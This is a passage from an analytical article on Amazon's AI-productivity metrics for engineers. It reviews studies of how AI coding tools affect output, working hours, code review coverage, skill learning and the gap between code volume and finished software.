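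Such outcomes can take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. The senior engineers explain that Amazon had therefore sometimes relied on usage metrics, such as tokens and tool adoption, or throughput metrics, such as code changes and reviews. They call all of these "deeply flawed" and "disconnected from what matters". Using these metrics as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated.

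Yet they also write that the metrics correlate well with results and will probably do so for some time. One reason is that the teams that have embraced AI most, which they call frontier teams, have become more productive. The other is that teams and individuals who are not adopting AI or increasing their output metrics "are falling behind", in the passage that Tilo quotes. The correlation doesn't establish that AI caused the improvement, because strong teams, or teams whose work is easy to automate, may have adopted the tools first. The second reason is also partly circular if people count as falling behind when their output metrics don't rise. It implies that an engineer who delivers as much as she did last year is falling behind, which is very close to what engineers complained about in 2025.

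The senior engineers tell everyone to learn to use AI as soon as possible or "risk being left behind". But if an engineer has tried the current tools and they don't help with the work, the senior engineers say "that is a finding, not a failing", and that the engineer should document why, tell colleagues and a manager, and look for solutions. Managers should ask why teams around the 10th percentile of adoption aren't using AI effectively, and whether teams around the 90th are delivering enough to justify their heavy use. According to Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), managers should also have done production work with AI themselves and be able to describe one task where it helped and one where it didn't. The managers who had achieved most with AI tended to make time for their teams to learn, which would restore a little slack to programmers' schedules if other managers did the same.

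This is a large concession to the engineers Scheiber interviewed. Colleagues who disliked the tools because of the double-checking now have an approved way to say so, and managers have been told that a high count of code changes is a poor measure of an engineer. But writing up a negative finding takes time, and an engineer with only a few days to build a feature may find it easier to keep quiet. Neely sums up the conflict as "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted", and asks whether an engineer who reports that AI didn't help will end up in the percentile that managers are watching.

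Whether the tools relieve drudgery depends on how managers use the metrics. Osmonbekov quotes advice that it is appropriate for engineers to consider them, "with care and judgement", when thinking about their careers. Tilo notes that the memo doesn't specify whether the metrics count in performance reviews or promotions. The guidance that Terkowitz, Tilo and Sina describe doesn't limit output goals or extend deadlines.

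## What studies show about pace, checking and skill

The best evidence on what happens when an employer raises an output goal and supplies AI to meet it comes from outside Amazon. In June 2025, the month after Scheiber's article, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of merged, or accepted, pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records and covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

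### Twice the output in ten months

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. Output hardly changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising over months of use.

The doubling includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and set the change against that of colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their model works in logarithms, so the effects add up: 0.11 for starting to use AI and about 0.27 for the experience a developer had built up by April 2026. That gives

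e^0.38 = 1.46

or 1.46 times the old output, which is their main estimate and still too small a gain for half a team to match a full one. The figure could also be too high, because developers chose when to adopt AI and the most productive may have used it most. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither result is clear of chance by the usual standard, though both methods tend to understate an effect that grows with time.

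Longer hours explain little of the increase in pull requests. The average developer went from being active 14.1 days a month to 15.2, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. He and colleagues calculate that extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. After a developer adopted AI, the time between the first and last recorded actions of the day grew by about 40 minutes, but this may overstate how much the working day lengthened, since every added pull request leaves a timestamp and makes its author look busier.

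Timestamps can't show how hard anyone worked between them. A developer who opens 2.5 pull requests a day with a coding agent may be concentrating harder than before or waiting for the agent to finish. The study therefore shows that work sped up and the working day grew modestly longer, but not whether each hour became more intense.

Amazon's engineers probably had a harder time meeting such a goal. The company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on spending on AI tools, and by April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer on one of them, Claude Code. Much of its code was also new. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate stores of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Amazon had tens of thousands of old Java applications to upgrade. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound.

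For most of a year, the tools delivered much less than the goal called for. A twelve-month target gives the tools time to improve, but an engineer who has to finish a feature in a few days must make up the difference immediately. The engineers Scheiber interviewed faced such short deadlines, and they had the weaker tools of early 2025.

### More work without an order

Work intensified at a US technology company with about 200 employees even though management offered AI subscriptions without requiring anyone to use them. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's business school, studied the company from April to December 2025, watching people work two days a week, following internal messages and holding more than 40 interviews. They published their early findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026 as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

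Employees took on tasks that had belonged to others. Product managers and designers started writing code, and engineers then had to coach them, correct their code and finish their half-done pull requests. People sent prompts during lunch or meetings, and many kept several AI tasks running while they did something else. One engineer said, "you just work the same amount or even more."

This suggests that managers' goals are only part of the problem. Slack disappeared at the company without anyone having to raise a target, because employees filled their own pauses. Expectations then rose as people saw how much their colleagues were getting done. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for Berkeley that extra effort could become standard performance. An employer could abolish its output goals and still end up with a faster pace, much as the expected speed in Amazon's warehouses rises whenever most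 workers speed up.

Goals may still be harmful. Ranganathan and Ye studied one company, without a comparison group, and people who volunteer for extra work may also be thinking about their next review. But their findings make it harder to say how much of the strain at Amazon came from managers. A new goal may have set the pace for some engineers there, while for others it may only have required a pace that colleagues had already adopted.

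Simon Willison recognized the pattern in his own work when he wrote about the article in February 2026. He said that he often had two or three projects running in parallel, and that an hour or two of this used up nearly all his mental energy for the day, though he still found the tools productive. The tools can be both productive and tiring, which may be why a programmer can welcome them and still complain about the pace.

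Research on working hours is mixed. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Jiang, Park and colleagues used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that greater exposure to AI was associated with longer hours and less leisure. People who moved into a highly exposed job worked 3.5 hours more a week, according to Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025). The association was stronger where workers had little power to bargain for a share of the gains, and closer monitoring seemed to be one cause, which fits what Lawrence Katz told Scheiber. But the diaries end before coding agents arrived, and a person in an exposed occupation may not have used AI.

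Korean workers reported nearly the opposite. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 of them in May and June 2025, just as Scheiber's article appeared. Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time they saved had almost no correlation with changes in their output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job.

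These are workers' own estimates, and few of the respondents were programmers. Still, the survey suggests that a faster tool doesn't always speed up work by itself. Suh and Oh expect that organizations will have to make changes that reward output before saved time turns into more of it, and a higher output goal is one such change. If they are right, goals like Amazon's could take away slack that workers would otherwise have kept.

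In a smaller study closer to Amazon's situation, the software analytics company Multitudes followed more than 500 developers. They merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Multitudes' founder, Lauren Peate, said interviews suggested that pressure to get more done was adding to the hours. The data don't prove that AI caused either increase.

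### Who checks the code

The engineers at Amazon had complained that AI's work needed a lot of double-checking. At the company with the doubled target, people responded partly by checking less. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools did more of the reviewing instead, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

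The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so when the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number of such pull requests increased about ninefold. The share with written comments fell from 39% to 21%, but their number still rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 / 39 = 1.67). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

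So far this seems to have done little visible harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) did not rise, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But reverts are a crude measure, because they include only mistakes that someone notices and decides to undo. As He and colleagues point out, they miss other defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Google's DORA research team, however, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that teams using more AI were more likely to roll back changes after release, its leader, Nathen Harvey, told Scientific American.

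The company counted merged pull requests, so its figures captured the doubled output but not the loss of review. An Amazon engineer with a similar goal would have a reason to approve a colleague's change quickly, since time spent reviewing it adds nothing to her own count. Checking everything properly would mean extra work for her, so the goal can make the job more intense for careful reviewers and easier for careless ones.

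For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI tools, 158 in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, with 95 answering both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code, but respondents reported only a slight increase in code review. Much of the new effort went into directing the AI, judging what it produces and correcting its errors, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work". One participant described the job as "mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

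In both surveys, 84% felt more productive. Among people who answered both, the share who said AI had made their experience worse in at least one respect rose from 14% to 27% over the same six months. The most common problem was losing flow, programmers' term for uninterrupted concentration. On average, though, participants still rated the tools an improvement, including for flow and mental effort. The second survey closed only weeks before Scheiber's article, so it is a good match for the tools his sources were using. It is a weaker guide to their working conditions, because 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand and the researchers recruited mainly through their own professional networks. They also excluded people who had given up on AI.

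In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Supervision also includes approving actions, such as running a command or reading a file, whose effects may never show in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

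### Learning a skill and losing one

A newcomer who leaves debugging to AI may never learn to do it, which is a different problem from an experienced engineer getting worse at it. The worry at Amazon was about newcomers, and the best experiment with programmers is also about learning.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned half a chat assistant that could write complete solutions, while the others worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks as fast as possible, then took a quiz on Trio without help.

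The group with AI scored 17% lower, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes. It appeared at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so experienced coders also risk failing to learn something new. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and has no obvious interest in such a result.

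How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants let it write everything, and they averaged 19.5 minutes and a score of 39%. Seven asked it only to explain concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 22 minutes and a score of 65%. The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may have preferred to ask for explanations. But delegating is tempting for anyone with a deadline, and a manager who sees only the finished task would prefer the faster worker.

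The experiment used a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require less thought from the user. That would be worse for Amazon's junior coders, especially if they also hand over testing. But the participants spent only an hour with an unfamiliar library, while coders who spend a year on a team have colleagues who explain things and see the same problems again. The quiz followed immediately, so it doesn't show how much either group would have remembered a month later.

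Other experiments have not consistently found this effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Those who used the assistant for explanations gained the most, which matches the pattern among the programmers.

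There is less evidence that AI erodes a skill people already have. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and those who had received AI help did worse and persisted less once it was removed. But the others had just been practicing unaided, so the gap may come from practice the AI group missed rather than skill it lost. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise cautions that such results, including those of Shen and Tamkin, do not establish durable skill loss. To find such loss in programmers, researchers would have to test the same people on familiar work before and after a long period of using AI.

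Output figures don't measure how much junior engineers are learning. At the company that doubled its target, adopting AI raised output by 27% among engineers below senior rank, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among those one level higher, but these differences could be due to chance. Cui and colleagues found signs that newer employees gained most, whereas Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research in which only experienced programmers gained. Even if juniors and seniors gain equally, the juniors may be learning less than they used to. A junior who delegates everything to AI can produce as many pull requests as one who understands the code, and an employer that judges both by that number won't notice the difference until something breaks.

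### From code to finished software

Much of the dispute over pace depends on what an output goal counts. Demirer and colleagues found that the increase in output shrank at every stage of the work, including between commits and releases. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects.

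Their explanation is that people remain a bottleneck. In their model, each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what to release. How easily one can stand in for the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. That is low, and a simple example shows how much it matters. Suppose that at one stage the arriving work A and the human effort H count equally, and that both start at 1. Output is then

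Y = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI doubles A while people do the same amount as before, output rises by only 21%. If A grows without limit, output still can't rise by more than 26%. To double it, people would have to put in at least 59% more effort, however much code the AI wrote.

The real stages don't have equal weights, and a count of releases may miss some gains because each release may now contain more. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, which is a good part of what Amazon's engineers do. Still, customers don't seem to be getting much more. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose or at least did not fall, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase.

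These figures make some output goals much more reasonable than others. In 2026, Amazon's retail division wanted some teams to triple their code output. That is close to the 2.8-fold rise in commits, so a team with the best tools might reach it without working much harder. A tenfold increase is plausible only in lines of code. Tripling finished features would be much harder, because the tools have raised releases by about 30%. A manager who asks for three times as many features because code appears three times as fast is asking people to make up most of the difference by working harder or checking less.
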